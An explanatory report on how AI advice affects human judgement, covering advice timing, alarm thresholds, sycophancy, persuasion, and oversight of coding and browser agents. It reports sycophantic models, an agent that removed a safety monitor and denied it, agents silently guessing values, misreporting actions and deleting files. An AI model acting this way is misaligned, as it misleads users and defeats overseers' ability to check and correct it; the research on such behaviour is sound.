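Answering before seeing the advice didn't clearly take longer. The median time per image was 139 seconds, compared with 152 when the advice came first, but the radiologists' speeds varied so much that a real difference could easily go undetected in a group of 19. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung scans, AI marks added about 78 seconds per case when they appeared after the radiologist's own reading and saved about 11 seconds when they appeared alongside the scan, but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

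Swaroop and colleagues' experiments show more clearly that answering before seeing the advice can take longer. People used a list of rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens, and the AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, people without a timer took 65 seconds per alien if they answered first and 48 if they saw the advice first, and their scores were almost the same. In the second, the order made no clear difference to people without a timer. With a countdown on the screen, people who saw the advice first were faster but followed more of the bad advice. Their overall accuracy was not clearly worse, so showing advice first may suit hurried work in which all mistakes are about equally serious, but it is harder to justify where following a wrong recommendation could be dangerous.

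Trials with doctors also haven't settled whether AI advice should come before or after the doctor's own judgment. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or second opinion, but the doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested *cognitive forcing functions*, design features that interrupt a quick decision to make the person think. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

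Some participants worked without the AI. Others immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, with or without a statement of its confidence. Each of the three forcing designs delayed the suggestion differently. People had to answer first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

The table shows how often people found the right ingredient. The first column of figures is an estimate that follows from the other two.

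| | AI right | AI wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion at once | about 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | about 67% | 27% | 57% |

With forcing, people accepted 48 per cent of the AI's wrong suggestions, compared with 64 per cent without it. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people also rejected more correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs didn't clearly differ, so the experiment can't show which is best.

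Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but on average they were only slightly less willing to use them often (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), a difference that could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted a system less tended to do better when its suggestions were wrong. This may be because people dislike the effort that helps them avoid following wrong suggestions, or because people who notice mistakes come to like the system less.

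Buçinca and colleagues also compared people by their *need for cognition*, or how much they enjoy mental effort. Forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient despite a wrong suggestion. Accuracy rose from 8 to 29 per cent among people who enjoy effort and from 9 to 26 per cent among the rest. On the full task, which also required finding the best replacement, only people who enjoy effort clearly improved, from 2 to 11 per cent. They were also the only group that clearly liked the forcing designs less.

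Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three interventions for language models, and each reduced over-reliance in at least some set-ups. Only one, a disclaimer on law school admission questions, also reduced under-reliance.

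In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people had to write their own response before they saw the AI's. This did not offset the harm from the AI's errors, and people relied on the AI more once they no longer had to write first, perhaps to save effort. The paper recommends forcing people to think only when the AI isn't highly confident. This would also fit the theory that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, because being forced to think takes effort every time but helps mainly when the AI is likely to be wrong.

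### Advice during longer tasks

People form their views gradually when they write a report or weigh many documents, so an AI can help at the beginning, at the end or throughout. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, compared these timings in a study of 393 people. Each participant played a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. They read seven documents of varying quality and wrote an essay justifying their decision. Most could use a chatbot that had the documents, in the first third of the session, in the last third or throughout.

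The essay score counts valid arguments, references to documents and judgements of how far to trust them, with deductions for errors:

| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Among people given 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start scored higher than those who got it late, but among people given 30 minutes they scored lower. This reversal as a whole is well supported (p < 0.001), though the differences between individual groups given 30 minutes could be due to chance. People who had the chatbot from the start gained little from the extra 20 minutes and added hardly any arguments of their own.

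In the longer session, people with late access also wrote less one-sided essays than people without the chatbot, though they made about as many arguments. Eight of the 48 first argued only against the offer, then added arguments in its favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies. For work without a tight deadline, a designer could therefore have people write a draft before offering the AI as a critic.

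Delaying a recommendation can have a similar effect in an emergency, provided that people use the delay to decide. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants judged against a countdown whether injured patients needed treatment such as a blood transfusion, and a recommendation appeared partway through. When the recommendation was wrong, participants who had already answered correctly kept their answer 29 times and switched to a wrong one twice. Those who hadn't yet answered were wrong 6 times out of 12. The comparison is only suggestive, because people probably took longer over cases they found hard.

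### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Sometimes "I don't know" is the best answer a person can give. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects how often people give that answer, in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as a turtle's colour in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

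In one experiment, people without the AI answered "I don't know" 44 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people who could ask it. Three later experiments added incentives, and the table shows the last two. In some groups, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
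|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, with incentives | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice displayed automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice displayed automatically, with incentives | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Making people ask for the advice offered little protection, because they asked for it on about five questions out of six. But in the Nairobi clinic, few clinicians asked for AI Consult's opinion when it was available only on request. People who have to ask for advice can therefore use it almost constantly or hardly at all, depending on how easy it is to ask and how much they want an answer.

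Incentives made people ask the AI less often and answer more accurately, but they helped only partly. Going by the last row, people with the AI lost an average of about 6.5 cents per question, compared with 0.7 cents for people without it. Anyone who always said "I don't know" would have lost nothing. In one experiment, people without incentives rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 when they could ask the AI and 30 when they couldn't.

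The choice of questions limits what these results show. Because the AI was nearly always wrong, the experiments show that people will give up "I don't know" for bad answers. Some must also have given up right answers, since people with the AI got fewer questions right. But Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they rule out sensible delegation. Participants didn't know that the questions had been picked to make the AI fail. If chatbots had usually answered their questions correctly in the past, it was reasonable to expect the same here, especially when there was no penalty for mistakes.

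The experiments also can't show how much AI harms accuracy in everyday use. If the AI were usually right, fewer people would say "I don't know", and most of those who answered instead would be better off. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare with a reliable AI as it did in their experiments. Three stronger models often answered the other questions correctly, although all of them failed on the hardest. The most useful lesson for designers is that an AI that always answers can stop people from saying "I don't know", which would signal that the case needs more investigation. One remedy to test is a visible "not enough information" option for both the user and the AI.

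### Why people ignore alerts

An alert is advice that the user didn't ask for, and it often interrupts other work. Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts if danger is rare. Suppose a system screens 10,000 cases, of which 1 per cent are dangerous. It detects 95 per cent of the dangerous cases and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the safe ones:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
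|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 1,085 | 8,915 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,085 alerts, or about 9 per cent, signal a real danger. A user who investigates every alert finds about ten false alarms for each real danger. She soon learns to expect a false alarm and may dismiss alerts without reading them, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

*Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. This is a poor strategy when people can't tell true alarms from false ones. A user who responded to a random 9 per cent of the alerts in the example would catch about 8 of the 100 dangerous cases. She should investigate every alert if the danger is serious enough to justify investigating a 9 per cent chance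 of it, and none otherwise.

Organizations may also turn off an alarm that sounds too often. The US Federal Aviation Administration had inhibited a low-altitude warning system at Guam to reduce nuisance alarms, so the system gave air traffic controllers no warning before Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill there in 1997.

People ignore correct alerts as well as false ones. Clinicians in the Kenyan trial seldom followed AI Consult's red alerts in full, although reviewers judged most of the alerts appropriate. A correct alert may arrive too late, recommend a test the clinic can't do, or repeat what the clinician already knows. A designer has to find out why clinicians ignore the alerts before changing the threshold that triggers them.

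### Responding to alarms and relaxing during silence

Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004) distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is relaxing when it is silent. This is a narrower sense of "reliance" than usual. In the example, silence is far more informative than an alert. Only 5 of the 8,915 silent cases are dangerous, or about 1 in 1,800, so relaxing is usually sensible. But nothing then prompts a person to look at those five. In Skitka and colleagues' flight simulator, students whose aid stayed silent missed far more events than students without an aid.

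*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) found that false alarms harmed overall performance more than missed dangers did in a test with 32 students. False alarms made people less willing to respond to alerts, as expected, but also less willing to relax when the system was silent. Missed dangers mainly had the second effect. A system that raises many false alarms can therefore lose much of its benefit, because people respond slowly to its alerts and keep checking when it is silent.

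### Graded alarms

If all alerts look the same, users can't tell a probable danger from a remote one. Suppose the system in the example gives 110 of its 1,085 alerts a high risk score, and 60 of those are real. The designer could show these 110 in red and the other 975, of which 35 are real, in yellow. A red alert would then be real 55 per cent of the time and a yellow one about 4 per cent. The red alerts could interrupt the user, while the yellow ones appear only in a list.

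Aircraft collision-avoidance systems grade their alerts by urgency. The first alert warns the crew of a nearby aircraft, giving them time to look for it, and a later one instructs them to climb or descend.

Hospital data suggest that clinicians accept more alerts when the alerts are graded by severity. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same database of dangerous drug combinations, only one of which displayed alerts differently according to severity. Clinicians accepted 29 per cent of alerts at that hospital and 10 per cent at the other. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100 and 34 per cent. The 100 per cent figure is weak evidence that clinicians paid more attention, because the system didn't let them proceed with those combinations. But they also accepted more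 of the moderately severe alerts, which they were free to override. The hospitals may have differed in other ways too.

### Setting the threshold and the interruption

The right threshold depends on the costs of misses and false alarms. If p is the chance that a case is dangerous, M the harm that a timely response would prevent and F the cost of a false alarm, an alert is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

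If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the system should alert the user whenever the chance of danger is above about 2 per cent. The next table applies these costs to three possible thresholds for the system in the example, with a false alarm counted as 1 and a miss as 50:

| Threshold | Detected | Missed | False alarms | Alerts that are real | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 990 | 9% | 1,240 |
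| Middle | 85 | 15 | 297 | 22% | 1,047 |
| High | 60 | 40 | 50 | 55% | 2,050 |

The middle threshold is best. Moving from it to the low threshold adds 703 alerts, of which only 10, or 1.4 per cent, are real. That is below the required 2 per cent, so the extra alerts do more harm than good. Overall, 9 per cent of alerts at the low threshold are real, but that average includes the alerts that already appear at the middle threshold.

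A designer can set up the alerts as follows:

1. Run the system on past cases with known outcomes, and count the misses and false alarms at each threshold. The cases should include as many safe ones as the system will meet in use, or the false alarms will look too rare.
2. Estimate the cost of a miss and of a false alarm with the people who will bear them. A false alarm costs the time to investigate it and any harm to the work it interrupts.
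3. Start with a high threshold and lower it only while the extra dangers detected are worth the extra false alarms.
4. Interrupt the user only if waiting would do harm and she can act on the alert at once. Other alerts can wait for a natural break, such as the end of a patient's visit.
5. Test the alerts with users, and measure how often they respond to real alerts, to false ones and to dangers that the system misses.

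The designer can also withhold advice that is unlikely to help. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested this with people judging whether defendants would reoffend. The AI's advice appeared only when past data suggested that the AI was more likely than the person to be right. People made better decisions this way than when they saw advice on every case. The experiment didn't test alarms, so it doesn't show that the same rule would work for them.

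The user test can change which threshold is best. Suppose a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. The low threshold would then be best if users acted on every alert. But if they acted on 40 per cent of alerts, real or false, at the low threshold and 80 per cent at the middle one, they would deal with 38 of the 100 dangerous cases at the low threshold and 68 at the middle one.

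## How a conversational assistant's manner affects judgement

A user can ask a conversational assistant for reasons and raise objections, and its replies may expose a bad answer. But she also notices how fluent, friendly and confident the replies are, and whether the assistant keeps its position when she objects. These cues can influence her even when they don't help her tell right answers from wrong ones.

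### Assistants that are always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how quickly people stop following a bad assistant. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if the two were the same size. They then discussed five of them with an "advisor", which in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer either every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

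In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant was unsure about. The table shows how often people switched to the assistant's answer:

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | With outcome feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, people followed an assistant equally often whether it had been right four times or wrong four times. Feedback made them more cautious, but 61 per cent still followed an assistant they had just seen fail four times. The researchers estimate that about 40 per cent of people this unsure of their answers would have switched answers by chance. Participants rated this assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so their trust had fallen further than their reliance.

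The third experiment, with 420 people, used a harder test. The last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants had a conversation with it. Others saw only a one-line hint naming the "correct" answer, with no reasons. The table shows how often people gave up their right answer:

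| | Conversation | One-line hint |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, assistant always right before | 67% | 25% |
| Feedback, assistant always wrong before | 21% | 6% |
| No feedback, assistant always right before | 38% | 19% |
| No feedback, assistant always wrong before | 48% | 16% |

Overall, conversation led 42 per cent of these confident, correct people to abandon their answers, while the hint led 17 per cent to do so. The difference between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be due to chance.

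Much of this switching was reasonable. People in the top row had seen the assistant be right four times, including twice when it contradicted answers they were confident about. Their confidence was also a poor guide, since 45 per cent of the answers participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. People without feedback had no record to go on, and they may have expected a chatbot to do well on science questions. The clearest over-reliance is the 61 per cent in the first experiment, where feedback had shown people that the assistant was wrong every time. Participants earned nothing for accuracy, so people with more at stake might be more careful.

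### What the conversation adds

Conversation also helped people tell right advice from wrong. In the third experiment's first four rounds, people without feedback discussed questions on which they had started out confident. When the assistant disagreed with them, they switched as follows:

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |
| One-line hint | 25% | 32% |

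At these rates, conversation leads to more right answers than the hint if the assistant is right in more than about 22 per cent of disagreements. The figure is rough, partly because one group received only right advice and another only wrong advice. In their first conversation, the two groups hardly differed. Still, the figure suggests that a designer with a fairly accurate AI shouldn't reduce its advice to a verdict alone just because conversation is persuasive.

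Users need some knowledge of their own to notice a bad argument. Jones and colleagues pooled all four experiments and estimated that people who were 50 per cent confident switched about equally often to right answers (83 per cent) and wrong ones (82 per cent). Among people who were 90 per cent confident, the figures were 77 and 60 per cent. Many people consult an assistant because they don't know the answer, and they are the least able to notice when its argument is bad.

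In the fourth experiment, either GPT-5 or another participant gave the advice, and everyone received feedback. The first time their adviser disagreed with them, people adopted GPT-5's answer 83 per cent of the time and the other person's 50 per cent. A perfect record increased people's use of GPT-5's advice much more than their use of a human's. On the last question, people followed GPT-5's advice 90 per cent of the time after a perfect record and 55 per cent after a mixed one. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent. The human advisers had no special knowledge of the questions, and some gave muddled reasons for right answers, so the comparison doesn't show that people prefer a chatbot to an expert.

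The transcripts show that when the model flattered a participant in its opening message, the odds that the participant ended up agreeing with the model were about two and a half times as high. Flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the agreement. Participants who enjoy mental effort resisted persuasion better, but those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject did not.

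The models' replies to objections gave some indication of whether their answers were right. They backed down in 8 per cent of conversations in which they had to argue for a wrong answer, but only once in the 1,467 conversations in which they argued for a right one. A user who saw the assistant back down could therefore conclude that it had been wrong. But a user can't take persistence as a sign that the assistant is right, because the models usually persisted when they were wrong too. GPT-5 never backed down in 702 conversations, though the researchers had by then dropped the questions that led to the most concessions.

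### When agreement stops being evidence

Backing down is also uninformative if an assistant does it whenever the user objects. This is a form of *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. It is a fault in how a decision aid delivers information, because the assistant's agreement depends little on whether the user is right.

Suppose a user is 60 per cent sure of her answer to a yes/no question, and this confidence is well calibrated. A candid assistant agrees with 90 per cent of her right answers and 20 per cent of her wrong ones. A sycophantic assistant has the same knowledge but holds back most of its disagreement, so it agrees with 98 per cent of her right answers and 90 per cent of her wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is right after the assistant agrees is

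Candid: (0.6 × 0.90) / (0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.20) = 0.87

Sycophantic: (0.6 × 0.98) / (0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.90) = 0.62

| | Candid assistant | Sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance she is right after it agrees | 87% | 62% |
| Chance she is right after it disagrees | 16% | 23% |
| Her accuracy if she switches whenever it disagrees | 86% | 63% |

The candid assistant can raise the user's accuracy by 26 percentage points, and the sycophantic one can raise it by only 3. If the user mistakes the sycophantic assistant for the candid one, they will be 87 per cent sure of answers that are right 62 per cent of the time.

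An assistant can mislead a user without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models an assistant that picks its examples to fit the user's hypothesis. For example, a user trying to work out a rule for sequences of three numbers might think each number must be two more than the last, when the real rule is only that the numbers increase. If the assistant offers 4, 6, 8 and then 10, 12, 14, both examples are correct, but they fit both rules and so can't reveal the user's mistake. They also seem to support the user's rule, because it would be an odd coincidence for both sequences to go up by twos if any increasing numbers were allowed. Even a perfectly rational user who didn't know how the assistant chose its examples would grow more confident in the wrong rule.

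In the paper's experiment, people searched for a hidden number rule. Those who used an ordinary GPT model became more confident between the first and third rounds, by 5.4 points on average. They were less likely to find the rule than people who saw random sequences that fitted it, some of which contradicted what those people expected.

A sycophantic manner may not always raise people's confidence more than an objective one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed everyday tasks with an assistant whose manner was objective, ordinary, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. Their confidence rose by an average of about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with no clear difference between the four manners (p = 0.30). But they rated the objective assistant as less respectful (3.66 out of 5) than the strongly sycophantic one (4.47). A company that chose between those two by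 user ratings could easily release the worse adviser.

A designer can measure sycophancy directly by putting questions with known answers to the model three times each: once without the user's view, once with a correct view and once with an incorrect one. The first run shows whether the model answers correctly when it hasn't been given the user's view. The other two give the rates at which it agrees with correct and incorrect views, which are used in the Bayesian calculation. A product that asks users for their own answer before showing advice should not pass that answer to the model.

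### Persuasion and accuracy

Companies can also make a model more persuasive on purpose. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Further training for persuasion increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructions in the prompt increased it by up to 27 per cent. Using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual mattered less. Where the training and instructions made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate, according to a check of 466,769 of the models' claims.

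The number of claims may explain much of this persuasive power. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its output, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the human experts. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasion, though this doesn't show how well the number of claims predicts any one person's change of mind. If checking a claim takes one minute, a user would need over half an hour to check one conversation. Limiting the number of claims per reply would make checking more practical, but might leave out something the user needs.

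A persuasive model can be accurate. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 made false statements in about 5 per cent of conversations when it argued for right answers, compared with 35 per cent for human advisers. When it had to argue for wrong answers, it made false statements in 96 per cent. People are most at risk of being misled when the developer instructs the model to persuade them, or rewards it for doing so, regardless of the truth.

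A seller has an obvious motive to use an assistant's manner to influence shoppers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), one in five products on display was sponsored. Talking to a shopping assistant did not by itself clearly lead people to choose sponsored products more often than an ordinary search page did. When the assistant only listed sponsored products first, people chose one 26.8 per cent of the time. How far people shifted towards sponsored products depended on how the assistant promoted them and how openly.

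### What developers ask of their models

Developers try to control such behaviour partly through written rules. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which it reorganized on 29 October 2026 around five values. OpenAI describes faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation. The other four values are minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long new version of the constitution for its model, Claude.

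OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both call for honesty about uncertainty. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's models should be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users may ask for a particular perspective, but a model shouldn't adopt one just because the user would probably like it. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to avoid even white lies, which ordinary manners allow, and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has.

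Both companies want the model to voice concerns but leave the user's own decisions to her. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will later think as her decision. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes another example in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). A user who once asked the assistant to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. The assistant should ask whether she intends an exception, rather than refuse or place the order straight away.

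The rules on dependence are also similar. If a user asks the model to do something she has said she wants to learn, the Model Spec tells it to explain the trade-off briefly and let her choose between having it do the task and working on it together. The model should not give her an unwanted lecture when she asks for help, and it should encourage her relationships with other people, not replace them. Anthropic's constitution asks whether the user would, on reflection, endorse her reliance on Claude. Someone who only wants working code may be happy never to learn programming, while someone who depends on Claude for emotional support may also need help finding other support.

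The two documents differ more in method. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and Claude's constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. An outsider can check a transcript against a rule more easily than against a virtue, but good character is supposed to guide the model where no rule fits.

### How well models comply

Neither approach guarantees the behaviour it describes. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Only a week before the update, OpenAI had reported a case in which an agent got rid of a safety monitor and later denied it.

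The best-known failure of manner came in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training, more evaluations and more ways for users to test models before release. More user feedback may not help much if people rate a flattering assistant as more respectful.

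Anthropic has also found sycophantic behaviour in Claude. In a study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, this behaviour appeared in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships, but was less common overall. On both subjects, users seldom get a clear outcome that could show them the advice was bad.

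### Warm or neutral

Designers disagree about whether an assistant should have a personality. Some favour a neutral, tool-like manner, arguing that friendliness adds nothing to the evidence and may make people less critical. Others reply that good advice is useless if people resent it or stop asking for it, so they want the assistant to be warm or direct.

OpenAI has moved somewhat towards a neutral style. Its *sharing the latest model spec* describes an earlier Model Spec that made "warm, empathetic, and helpful" the default style. The October 2026 version drops the instructions to be warm and to love humanity, and leaves most style choices to the user's preferences. Mowshowitz thinks this is a mistake because loving humanity is a value, not a style.

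*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to be warmer made more errors. The increase was about 3.4 percentage points larger when users stated a belief, which is when they most needed candour. But the training changed what the models answered as well as how they sounded, so the result doesn't show that a friendly tone is harmful when the answer stays the same.

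The main argument for warmth is that people may be more willing to listen to a warm assistant. Users found the objective assistant less respectful, and people who feel slighted might ignore it even when it is right, but respect ratings can't establish that they do. The evidence for directness is somewhat better, because people who were confident and wrong switched to the right answer far more often after an argument than after a bare hint. The assistant in that experiment was direct in that it took a position and gave reasons for it, which it could do in a warm or neutral tone.

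A designer can separate the effect of an assistant's tone from the effect of its content by settling the answer first and then having a model rewrite it in different tones. After checking that every version makes the same claims with the same stated confidence, she can randomly assign users to a tone. If the warmer version leads people to accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones, it is the better choice. If people accept more of both, the choice depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its mistakes would do.

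## Keeping people informed about the work of AI agents

A user can judge a conversational assistant's answers one at a time, but when she gives a task to an AI agent, she becomes responsible for a long series of actions, most of which she never sees. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. In the median session, the agent took 59 actions, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command.

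The agent can also work for long periods without needing her. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops, but by January 2026 one in a thousand of these stretches lasted over 45 minutes. Few people watch a screen for that long. Some of an agent's actions also can't be undone. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, about 0.3 per cent of actions, or roughly one for every five sessions, matched a list of irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder.

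### Situation awareness

A person supervising an AI agent needs what human-factors researchers call *situation awareness*. Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. Suppose an agent is preparing a file for an outside auditor, who is allowed to see only the invoice totals. The supervisor perceives that the agent has created a file, understands that it contains the full invoices, and anticipates that sending it would break her instructions. A display that lists only file names supports only the first level.

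People who only monitor a system tend to lose awareness of what it is doing. A National Academies committee attributes this to lapses in vigilance, poor feedback from the system and the lower engagement of people who aren't doing the work themselves. Automation also frees people to do other things, which then take their attention, and a clearer display doesn't help while they are looking elsewhere. As a result, the more a system does and the more reliable it is, the less likely its supervisors are to know enough to take over. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum.

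Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of supervisors' attention in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code and were asked to approve its commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary one. Testers rejected it only 13.6 per cent of the time. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

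The decline may partly reflect differences between people, because testers who read little get through more requests. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

### Plans and progress displays

A plan lets the supervisor judge whether the agent has understood the task and chosen a sensible approach while changing course is still easy. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action. Most single actions are routine, so the difference doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, but they clearly use plans to redirect the agent.

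An agent writes its plan before it knows what it will find. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that, on average, agents did not carry out about 28 per cent of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to correct the code afterwards when an agent had departed from its plan, so a display that flagged every departure would mostly raise false alarms.

A plan also leaves out small choices that can decide the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six users noticed. They couldn't have seen this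 in the plan, because the agent estimated the price only after failing to find it.

A progress display can reveal an agent's problems as they happen. Magentic-UI lists each action with a short description, groups the actions under summaries, and shows screenshots and a live view of the browser. A user who is watching can see that the agent is stuck or on the wrong website, and step in. But study participants wanted to do other work while the agent worked, and when they came back they found the text long, repetitive and hard to pick up again. The text could also be wrong. One user read that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order and believed it, although the basket contained two.

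One remedy is for the agent to stop and ask. Claude Code asks over twice as often on very complex tasks as on very simple ones, and it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic cautions that it may not be asking at the right moments. In the aquarium task, a question at the right moment would have let the user decide what to do about the missing price before the agent used a guess to calculate the total.

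### Requests for approval

An approval request lets the supervisor prevent a harmful action instead of discovering it later, but only if the request shows her what the action will do. Most requests in current products are a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The paper examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effects.

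The invoice file comes from an experiment on what a request should show. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In the invoice case, the agent asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is harmless, but several steps earlier the agent copied the full invoice rows into the file. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request:

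| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

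For the invoice file, the statement explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. The statement made no difference when the problem depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the statement. Real supervisors would probably miss more unsafe requests than these volunteers did, because far fewer than half of the requests they review are unsafe.

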